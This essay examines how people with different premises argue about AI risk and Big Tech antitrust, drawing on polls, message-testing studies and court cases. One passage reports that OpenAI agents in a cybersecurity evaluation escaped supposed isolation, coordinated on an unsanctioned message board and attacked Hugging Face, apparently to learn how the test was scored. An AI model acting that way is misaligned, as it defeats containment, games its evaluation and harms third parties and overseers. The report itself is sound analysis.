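Nora and Sam could set aside their disagreement about danger and look for a policy they both want. The American philosopher John Rawls built a theory of politics on a similar idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that a free society will always contain people with incompatible religions and philosophies, but that they can support the same principles of justice for their own reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he believes people should run their own lives. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. He distinguished it from a truce, which either side would break once it was strong enough.

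In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest version, which he called incompletely theorised agreement. People often agree on what to do in a particular case without settling the general theory. For example, two people can both want to protect an endangered species, one because she thinks humans have duties to nature and the other because he thinks the species may be useful. Rawls wanted agreement on the basic principles of a whole society, but Sunstein thought people could often do without agreement on principles.

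Nora and Sam need only Sunstein's version. They write a list of possible rules, and each marks the ones they could live with, without giving reasons. Both mark a rule that outsiders must test new models and publish the results. Nora wants it because the tests might reveal a dangerous model in time. Sam thinks companies exaggerate what their products can do, which is why he dismissed the chief's warning, and he would like somebody independent to check their claims.

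Next they look for where their reasons lead them to want different things. If a model fails its tests, Nora wants the law to block its release, but Sam only wants customers to know. So they agree that the results must be published and leave out the ban. Then they ask what would make either of them withdraw. Sam would if only the biggest companies could afford the tests, so they add a limit on the cost. The agreement is narrower than the law Nora wanted, and it will be harder to keep the first time a model fails.

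In November 2025, two teams with very different views of AI published an agreement of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* explains that some of them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

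The article lists 11 points of agreement. Several are policies, including independent audits, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and a rule against giving current AI systems control of things like nuclear weapons. The teams also agree that rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve that rapidly, but they think openness is useful either way.

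Some of these agreements won't last. Both teams expected that AI able to do virtually everything as well as the best humans would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was a long way off, but the *AI 2027* team only just agreed, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. They also think it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is safe. They expect other methods of control to fail as AI becomes superhuman unless researchers solve alignment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in those methods. An agreement about today's systems may be worth turning into law before the systems change.

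Two days of looking for agreement went into this article, and many opponents wouldn't be willing to spend that time. But the 2023 collaboration also found sceptics who wanted action. One unworried participant said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. Agreements like these are useful to advocates who need votes from several parties.

### Arguing about the premise itself

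Sometimes no other policy will do, and Nora has to challenge Sam's premise directly. She first states it in words he accepts: nobody should act on a long argument about something that has never happened. Then she looks for a case where he would break this rule. He agrees that engineers shouldn't open a bridge if their calculations show it would collapse under a load it has never carried, but he says this is different because engineers have tested the theory behind those calculations on other bridges.

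Sam's premise is narrower than it sounded, because he accepts arguments about things that have never happened if somebody has tested each step. Nora can take her argument step by step, starting with tests of whether AI systems resist being shut down. Sam can question her premise in turn by asking about long arguments that turned out wrong, such as the 1960s prediction that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. She may have to admit that doubts about each step add up, as the formula for confidence in a conclusion implies.

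Fogelin could reply that if one question about a bridge could change Sam's rule, it was never a framework proposition. That may be right, but neither of them could have known that before she asked the question.

Experts who try this with each other often run into the difficulty Fogelin described. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. But the team says its strongest response is everything it has written, so a reader can't judge one premise without taking on the whole system. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related complaint, that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional,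 factual, causal and moral. It traces the dispute about extinction mainly to a causal premise about whether people can design a complex system to behave as they want or its behaviour emerges in ways nobody planned.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar split in a survey of AI experts. Of the 1,090 people emailed, 111 responded, most of them academic researchers. One cluster of answers treated AI as a tool people can control, and the other treated it as an agent they may not be able to control. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

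Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of the experts knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and their own survival. Those who knew more were a little less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the causation could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

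The survey also tested whether reading would change anyone's mind. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: a leading AI researcher's summary of the alignment problem, an older essay about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news story that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had about the same effect. The sample was too small to support Field's interpretation that this is a sign of robust worldviews. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so even the usual effect of an opinion piece would have been almost impossible to detect.

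The unworried participants in the 2023 collaboration are better evidence of whether knowing the arguments changes people's minds. They had read the main arguments and could restate them, and their median estimate of the danger still ended at 0.12%. But the institute recruited them because they had already considered the danger and dismissed it, so explaining the arguments may have more effect on the many experts who have barely heard them.

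## How do clashing premises shape the argument over technology companies?

The forecasters who argued about extinction disagreed about how the world works. The argument over large technology companies is usually shallower, because most people accept several of the premises on both sides and disagree about how much each one matters.

Many people judge technology companies by their products, which are cheap or free and mostly work well. Some think nobody should hold so much private power, even if they use it well. Others object that a few companies control what people can say and read, or that their products harm children. And some believe that a firm that won its customers honestly has a right to run its business as it likes.

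Suspicion of technology companies is common in both parties. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2024, about nine in ten Republicans and three quarters of Democrats thought social media companies probably censor political views they dislike. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) cites a Navigator Research poll of American battleground areas in which 86% said it was important for the next Congress to set stricter safety standards for the industry.

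*What the UK public thinks about AI* covers some of the other premises, but only as they apply to AI. It draws on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 British adults by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, in which 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and 10% thought it would benefit working or middle-class people. Worry about children's safety was 14 points higher among women than men. Among people who had used AI tools, 31% were excited about AI, compared with 11% of those who hadn't. Only 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines to stronger laws, so few people seem to apply the premise of free enterprise to AI.

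These polls show how common a premise is better than they show how much it matters to people. Almost anyone will agree that children should be safe and that free maps are useful. Some questions also combine several premises. In the Navigator poll that Winsor cites, 65% accepted a description of AI executives as a "corrupt elite" who sell harmful, addictive products and use the money to manipulate politics. Someone could agree because they worry about their children's phones, object to campaign donations, or dislike billionaires, and an advocate would need a different argument for each.

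### One proposal, five arguments

Suppose an advocate wants to make Google share its search data with rivals. The data records what people search for and which results they click, and search engines use it to improve. Sharing it would help rivals compete with a dominant firm without breaking that firm up. The advocate's argument for sharing will depend on which premise the audience starts from.

| Premise | The case for sharing the data | What it has to prove | Who is likely to reject it |
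|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, useful products | Rivals could build better search engines, and advertisers would pay less | Rivals are behind because they lack data, not because they are worse at search | People who like Google and pay nothing for it |
| Private power | One company shouldn't control what people find in nine searches out of ten | Such power is wrong even if the company uses it well | People who think they can leave whenever they want |
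| Control of speech | With several good search engines, no company could bury a political view | Google's rankings are unfair, or could easily become so | People who mainly want companies to remove more lies |
| Harm to children | Parents could pick a safer search engine | Rivals would compete on safety and not for children's attention | Parents who would prefer a direct rule |
| Free enterprise | New firms can't get started while Google pays to keep them out | Paying for the best position is exclusion, not ordinary business | People who think the data is Google's property |

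The argument from children is weak, and an advocate would do better to leave it out. Even a parent who fully accepts its premise will wonder what it has to do with search data.

Premises about speech and enterprise can each support either side. In *FTC v. Meta* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation opposes a government suit over Instagram on the grounds that needless enforcement will discourage new platforms on which Americans can speak, write and publish. An audience that cares about free speech can also hear it used to argue against big companies. The two arguments rest on different factual premises about whether enforcement leads to more platforms or fewer.

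The first and last rows of the table both depend on whether people choose Google or just end up with it. A believer in free markets can reasonably say that changing a search engine takes a minute, so anyone who hasn't done it must be content. In a field experiment published in 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and his co-authors paid people to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and about a third preferred to keep it afterwards. But when the researchers simply made people choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. Both sides can find support in these results, because some people underrate the alternative until they try it, but most would pick Google anyway.

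### Attacking the test or meeting it

Since the late 1970s, American courts have mostly judged monopoly cases by whether a company's conduct harms consumers, usually through higher prices, lower quality or less innovation. An advocate who thinks a company is too powerful can argue against that test or try to prove such harm.

As a Yale law student, Lina Khan criticised the antitrust test that focuses on short-term consumer prices in a 2017 article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*. Amazon was hard to fault on prices because it had spent years accepting low profits in order to grow, and Khan argued that this was the problem with the test. One of her examples was the company behind Diapers.com, which turned down an approach from Amazon in 2009. Amazon then cut its own nappy prices sharply, the smaller company agreed to sell itself to Amazon in 2010, and Amazon later made its discounts less generous.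 A court that looked mainly at short-term prices would have treated the initial price cuts as a benefit to parents.

Under the usual rule, the victim of such price-cutting must show that the bigger firm was likely to earn back its losses by raising prices later. Khan replied that a company with many lines of business can earn them back elsewhere, for example through the fees it charges sellers. She proposed either returning the law to its earlier twentieth-century aim of protecting competition itself, or accepting that some platforms will dominate and regulating them like utilities.

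The government's search case against Google mostly stayed within the accepted test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) argues that Google broke the law by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year, almost four times all its other search costs combined. The contracts covered about half of the search market. Without those users, rivals couldn't collect enough data to improve and win users later. Search is free, so the Department couldn't show that searchers were overcharged, but the trial judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google charged advertisers more than a competitive market would allow.

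A judge can accept this case without thinking that size is bad. The Justice Department accepts that a company may become a monopoly by having a better product, and Google relies on the same principle. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes Google's argument that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it gave their users the best experience. The two sides share a moral premise and disagree about how Google kept its position. This helps an advocate, because documents and testimony can settle that disagreement.

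Khan, the best-known critic of the consumer test, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2021. The FTC enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. When it sued Amazon in 2023, Khan had to persuade a judge, and the case relied largely on the test she had criticized. The agency accused the company of punishing sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere and of keeping prices high across the internet.

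### What the courts decided

Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text advertisements beside search results. In September 2025 he banned its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data with rivals and supply them with search results. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser, which the government had wanted it to sell, and continue paying to be the default search engine as long as the deals weren't exclusive. Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes these remedies as only modest limits.

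Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to overturn the verdict, and the government wants a ban on the payments. Mehta had refused a ban partly because it might hurt companies that depend on Google's money. The Department doesn't dispute that risk, but says a court must first make sure that its remedy restores competition, and may weigh harm to Google's partners only when choosing between remedies that would work. So this part of the appeal, like many disputes over values, is about which consideration comes first. Both sides asked the court in October 2026 to hear the appeals as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

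The FTC's case against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also relied on established law, and it failed. The agency said Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp before they could become serious rivals. It defined the market so that Meta's apps competed only with Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025, writing in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that it might once have made sense to separate social networking from social media, but that the distinction had since broken down. He found that Meta now competed with TikTok and YouTube, so it was not a monopoly.

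The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 it was still asking the appeals court to revive the case. One of its arguments is that the law required it to prove a monopoly only at the time it sued, in 2020, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*.

A third case concerned the systems that place advertisements on websites. In September 2026 a Virginia judge told Google to open up those systems but refused to break up the business. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, this was the two agencies' third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

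These cases can't show that arguing from accepted premises works and that attacking them doesn't. A judge has to follow precedent even if she thinks it unwise, so she can't reject the accepted test the way an ordinary listener could. The cases also had different facts and different judges, and the Google and Meta cases both used the accepted approach with opposite results. We don't know how Khan's argument would have done in the Google case. At most, the cases suggest that arguing from accepted premises isn't enough if the judge rejects the description of the market, as happened to the FTC in the Meta case.

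Khan's article should be judged by a different measure, because she was trying to change which premises people accept. Tech Policy Press calls the Meta ruling arguably the worst setback yet for a movement that has won support in both parties but few of the sweeping changes it wanted. Changing what officials and politicians believe about monopoly can take decades, as it did for the economists and lawyers who established the consumer test. Her article may have helped bring about lawsuits that used other arguments, though there is no way to tell how many prosecutors would have sued without it.

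Some of the evidence in the Google case would give almost any listener a reason to distrust the company. The Department's brief says that Google systematically destroyed employees' messages, including for several years after it had been told to preserve evidence, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence. A believer in free markets and a critic of private power can both be angry about that, but it does not give them a reason to choose one remedy over another.

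### The side effects of a moral argument

Advocates who don't have to convince a judge can still choose between a moral case and a practical one. Three experiments suggest that this choice affects more than how many people agree with them. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested messages against two technologies, crime surveillance and algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire. In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description and gave their views. A week later, they were randomly assigned to read either the same description or a version with arguments against the technology. The third experiment had only one session.

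The moral messages described the technology as harmful, unfair or a violation of people's liberty, while the non-moral ones described it as expensive and inefficient. Participants then rated their support and how strongly their position was connected to their core moral beliefs, a measure the researchers call moral conviction. The figures below are differences from the neutral description, in standard deviations.

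| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.43 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 2: hiring algorithms (1,590) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3: hiring algorithms (1,015) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
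| | Cost and inefficiency | −0.67 | −0.20 |

The moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive. The moral ones, however, left people seeing the issue as a matter of right and wrong, while the practical ones made it seem less like one. The analysis of the first experiment was exploratory, but the researchers registered in advance their prediction that the second would show the same pattern, and both the second and the third did.

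The third experiment also tested whether people would compromise. In a game with real money, participants picked one of six policies, from using the hiring algorithm fully to not using it at all. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view and that they would reach a deal only if both picked the same policy. People who had read the moral message conceded slightly less (0.16 standard deviations) than those who had read the neutral description. They were also keener on an imaginary candidate for mayor who would vote against any proposal that didn't match their position.

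These differences are small, and several were barely statistically significant. Non-moral messages lowered moral conviction but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, didn't make people more willing to compromise than the neutral description did. So the evidence for being cautious with moral messages is stronger than the evidence that non-moral ones help.

The effects on support are much larger than an advocate attacking Google should expect. Many participants probably had no firm view of hiring algorithms, and they answered immediately after reading. The researchers chose these topics partly because people's attitudes to them were fairly new.

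If someone seeking a law persuades people that Google's power is wrong in itself, they may volunteer, donate and vote on the issue, since people with strong moral convictions take part in politics more. They may also refuse a bill that only makes Google share its data, because it would leave that power in place. This kind of persuasion may therefore suit a campaign that needs many active supporters better than one that needs a few votes from the other party.

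### Billionaires as common ground

*What the UK public thinks about AI* reports a finding that looks ideal for advocates. Of the ways of framing AI regulation that the researchers tested, only "reining in billionaire tech power" appealed to supporters of both the Green Party, on the left, and Reform UK, on the populist right. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. Focus group participants reached the same idea on their own. When researchers asked one of them, called Mira, who would gain from AI, she said, "Not us. Just the billionaires."

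People's preference for one statement over another shows what they already think, and doesn't show that hearing the statement changed anyone's view of regulation. The survey also had people rate five policy messages for persuasiveness moment by moment, but such ratings poorly predict whether a message will change minds.

Green and Reform voters also have less in common than the slogan suggests. In the survey, 80% of people distrusted the government's ability to control AI. People leaving the Labour Party tended to go to the Greens if they still trusted the state to act, and to Reform if they didn't. A Green supporter who dislikes billionaires may therefore want a strong regulator, while a Reform supporter who dislikes them just as much may expect the billionaires to end up running it. An advocate who wins both over with the slogan still has to show that the regulator would be independent,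 perhaps by proposing to bar anyone who recently worked at a large technology company from running it.

### When critics repeat the sales pitch

Critics of technology companies take some of their premises from the companies themselves. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*, that many critics accept a company's inflated account of what its product can do and just add that the results will be terrible. He called this "criti-hype". One of his targets was *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary in which former technology workers describe social media as a machine for manipulating people's behaviour. Companies that sell advertising have good reason to want advertisers to believe that social media can do this.

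The premise that a technology company can steer people's minds is convenient for a critic because the company can hardly deny it in front of its advertisers. But the premise may be false. Research on political messages, for example, has found that tailoring them to personal data adds little to their effect. Anyone who has paid for online advertisements that sold nothing will also trust the critic less. The premise can even defeat the critic's purpose, since a legislator who believes it may decide that restricting the company would weaken the country.

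In Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments, telling people that surveillance systems and hiring algorithms cost too much and didn't work well reduced support for them about as much as moral warnings did. These practical messages were the opposite of criti-hype, and an advocate has to choose between them and criti-hype because the same audience won't believe that a system is both useless and all-powerful.

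Critics can accept Vinsel's complaint and still use some of what a company reveals about itself as evidence. A firm will tell advertisers that its product is irresistible whether or not it is, so that claim is hardly evidence. But Google probably wouldn't have spent $26 billion a year to be the default search engine if defaults made no difference.

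## Which messages about AI risk reach people who are not already worried?

People who want rules for AI start with an advantage because most of the public already reports some worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% said they were not.

It is easy to tell a pollster that you are somewhat concerned, though. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. In terms of the model of opinion, many people already judge AI to be dangerous but give the danger little weight. An advocate may therefore be talking to someone who doubts that AI is dangerous, or to someone who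 agrees but cares more about other things. A message that works on one of them may have no effect on the other.

### How far apart are the parties?

In 2025, party seemed to make little difference to how worried Americans were about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society, and the two parties again gave nearly the same answers.

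Some surveys from 2026 show wider gaps. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) covers 2,140 adults surveyed in September, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is also from September.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
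|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |
| AI is a high risk to society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 |
| AI will be bad for the country over ten years | 41% | 36% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 |
| AI will make children less safe online | 66% | 57% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 66% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 |
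| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 |
| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow, September 2026 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov, September 2026 |

The gap between the parties may have grown, but much of the difference probably comes from how the questions differ. When the Annenberg researchers asked about AI's overall effect on the country, the parties were seven points apart in early 2026 and five points apart by the summer. The gaps are wider on questions about how urgent the problem is or what the government should do about it.

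Republicans are less alarmed about AI than Democrats, but only 9% of them think the government has regulated it too much. Labow also found that similar shares of both parties want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control. An advocate can therefore rely on the premise that people should stay in control of AI, but she has to prove that they might lose control, which is a question of fact.

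The parties differ more sharply over whom they trust to regulate AI. The Washington Times (2026) cites Pew figures in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the same pattern in a February survey about the federal government. Democrats support rules more than Republicans do but have less trust in the people who would enforce them, probably in large part because the president is a Republican.

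### Ranking eighteen messages

The best-known test of messages about AI risk comes from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. They showed 1,063 Americans a random four of the 18 messages at a time and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

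Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Asking people to pick the best and worst messages works better than asking them to rate each one, because people often give everything a high mark. But it measures messages only against each other. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero, whether the whole set is very good or useless. Below are three invented sets of effects on support for an AI law, in points out of 100, that could all produce the same ranking.

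| | Jobs | Children | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the messages that persuade them | +6 | +5 | +2 |
| No message persuades anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People choose the messages they already agree with | +1 | +1 | +5 |

In the last row, a mother who already worries about chatbots picks the message about children because it expresses her own view well. It can't change her mind much, because she already held that view. She finds the extinction message far-fetched, but it is the only one that gives her something new to think about. The study had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after reading, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth.

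Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition, but they didn't ask anyone to sign one. Their focus groups give a reason to doubt that concern would lead to action. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One line about AI being a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled the mental health theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. A different set of extinction messages might have done better or worse.

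Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely. The difference matters to advocates because better evidence could persuade people who find the danger implausible but would do little for people who are avoiding the thought of death.

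The ranking is still useful for choosing a subject that will get attention. The campaign plans to raise AI on the political agenda through harms that people already recognise, then push for rules on testing, audits and liability that would also cover catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the plan could stall at age limits on chatbots. They also aimed it at groups who are already concerned and politically active, so it was not meant to show how to reach people who aren't worried.

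### A warning and a break-in

The firm Engagious tested whether a message could make catastrophic AI risk believable to people who doubted it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

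The script began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes and then to proposed rules. In late July, the part about catastrophe cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a testing organisation, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluation was scored.

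In new sessions in August, Engagious replaced the chiefs' warnings with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both conservatives and liberals, and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering.

The result fits how Sam would react, since he discounted a company chief's warning but not the records of a test. It also fits the 2023 forecasting project, in which unworried participants said that real demonstrations would shift their views. The first script may have failed because people distrusted the messengers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

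But this is weak evidence for how much the break-in helped. Engagious doesn't give the size of its groups or name a sponsor, and nobody was randomly assigned to one script or the other. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. Any of these changes might have made listeners more receptive. Engagious also didn't check whether people still felt the same a week later.

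An alarmed listener may also read too much into the story. It shows that AI agents can get out of a supposedly sealed test and attack someone else's computers together, but not that they could kill large numbers of people or that they meant any harm. Someone could accept every detail and conclude only that OpenAI needs better security. The break-in gives an advocate good evidence that people can lose control of AI systems, but she still needs other evidence for the rest of her argument.

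An advocate may be able to win support for an AI law without first convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. In both rounds of its research, Engagious tested specific measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a switch for turning AI off in a crisis. In July, participants supported six such measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives were reluctant about "more regulation" but more open to particular rules. Liberals liked the rules too, but some thought companies would flout them, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival.

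### Calming the fear of a takeover

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that advises campaigners on communication, gives almost the opposite advice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious. The institute wants the public to see AI as a matter of social justice, especially in policing, health care and child welfare, and it lists four assumptions that get in the way.

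| What people assume | What the institute thinks they miss as a result |
|---|---|
| Technology makes life easier, so AI is basically good | The harm done by scoring systems that help officials make decisions |
| AI is separate from people and competes with them | The people who choose the data, design the system and use the results |
| AI is a product that some can afford and others can't | The harm to people who never bought it |
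| AI is neutral, and harm comes from bad people using it | The need for rules on the whole industry |

The assumption that AI competes with people is an obstacle for FrameWorks, but it gives an advocate like Nora, who worries about catastrophe, a starting point. The assumption about bad people also helps her, because it makes a terrorist with an AI system easier to imagine than an AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, the messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. The low score for extinction therefore doesn't show that nobody will listen to talk of catastrophe.

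FrameWorks reports that people who had said AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious. They then focused on how people design and use it. The institute counts this as a success, because it considers the fear of a takeover a misconception that distracts from present harm. Nora would call it a failure, because the message calmed people about the danger she most wants them to take seriously.

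The evidence for this effect is thin. According to FrameWorks Institute, its research involved 8,255 people between 2022 and 2024, but the observations about takeover come from focus groups with 36 people and short interviews with about 100. Most of the others took part in three survey experiments, which had a control group that read nothing. Those experiments measured other things, such as whether people thought AI was unbiased or could run without humans. Two messages about the people behind AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the control group. FrameWorks also asked about support for AI laws, but the results it presents for its recommendations don't include any gain in that support.

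The surveys ended in March 2023. The message that humans interpret AI's results and put them to use has become less accurate since then, because agents now act on their own output. Someone who was told that people are involved at every stage might feel misled on hearing about Hugging Face.

The reassurance also depends on the premise that AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous, but most arguments about catastrophe don't rely on that. Nora can agree with a listener that AI is a computer program with no feelings, then point out that the agents didn't need feelings to break into Hugging Face. This is better than arguing about consciousness, which is a much harder question and would not settle whether anyone can control the program.

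*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 815 Americans, most of whom were randomly assigned to read seven or eight pages about AI in either human-like or plainer language. One version said that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on losing control of AI, on safety testing or on AI's effect on society. The result doesn't contradict FrameWorks' advice, since the FrameWorks definition states outright that AI isn't conscious. But advocates probably don't need to worry much about writing that a model "thinks".

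A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they had become more afraid of losing control was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues had also assigned these readers at random, so a comparison with the other groups was possible, but they only compared each person's answers before and after reading. This weakens the result on testing, because they asked different questions about it the second time, and the new questions may have been harder to answer favourably. The result on society is more reliable because the question stayed the same.

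If the articles did reduce confidence in testing, that could hurt an advocate who wants a law requiring it. A reader who concludes that AI is too dangerous to test may want a ban, or may decide that the law is pointless. She should explain what the tests can find as well as what might go wrong.

### An audience that chose to come

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections that colleagues had suggested, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience's opinions changed.

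Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

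People who came to hear about a book with that title were not a typical audience. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results would overstate the talk's effect. There was also no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously.

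The people who knew least about the subject moved most, which is the most promising result for an advocate. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average gain of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. But the people who knew little had started with about the same estimates as everyone else. They were new to the arguments but already worried, so their response is weak evidence of how someone who thinks the whole idea is silly would react.

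### Which findings depend on who was asking?

| Test | What the people behind it wanted | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | More public demand for AI rules | Each message with the other 17 |
| Engagious | A case for safety rules that works on both sides | A revised script with an earlier one |
| FrameWorks Institute | Support for AI that serves social justice | In surveys, readers with people who read nothing |
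| Hou and colleagues | To learn whether human-like language affects opinion | Two wordings of the same material |
| Kestin and Soares | To measure the effect of Soares's own event | The same people before and after |

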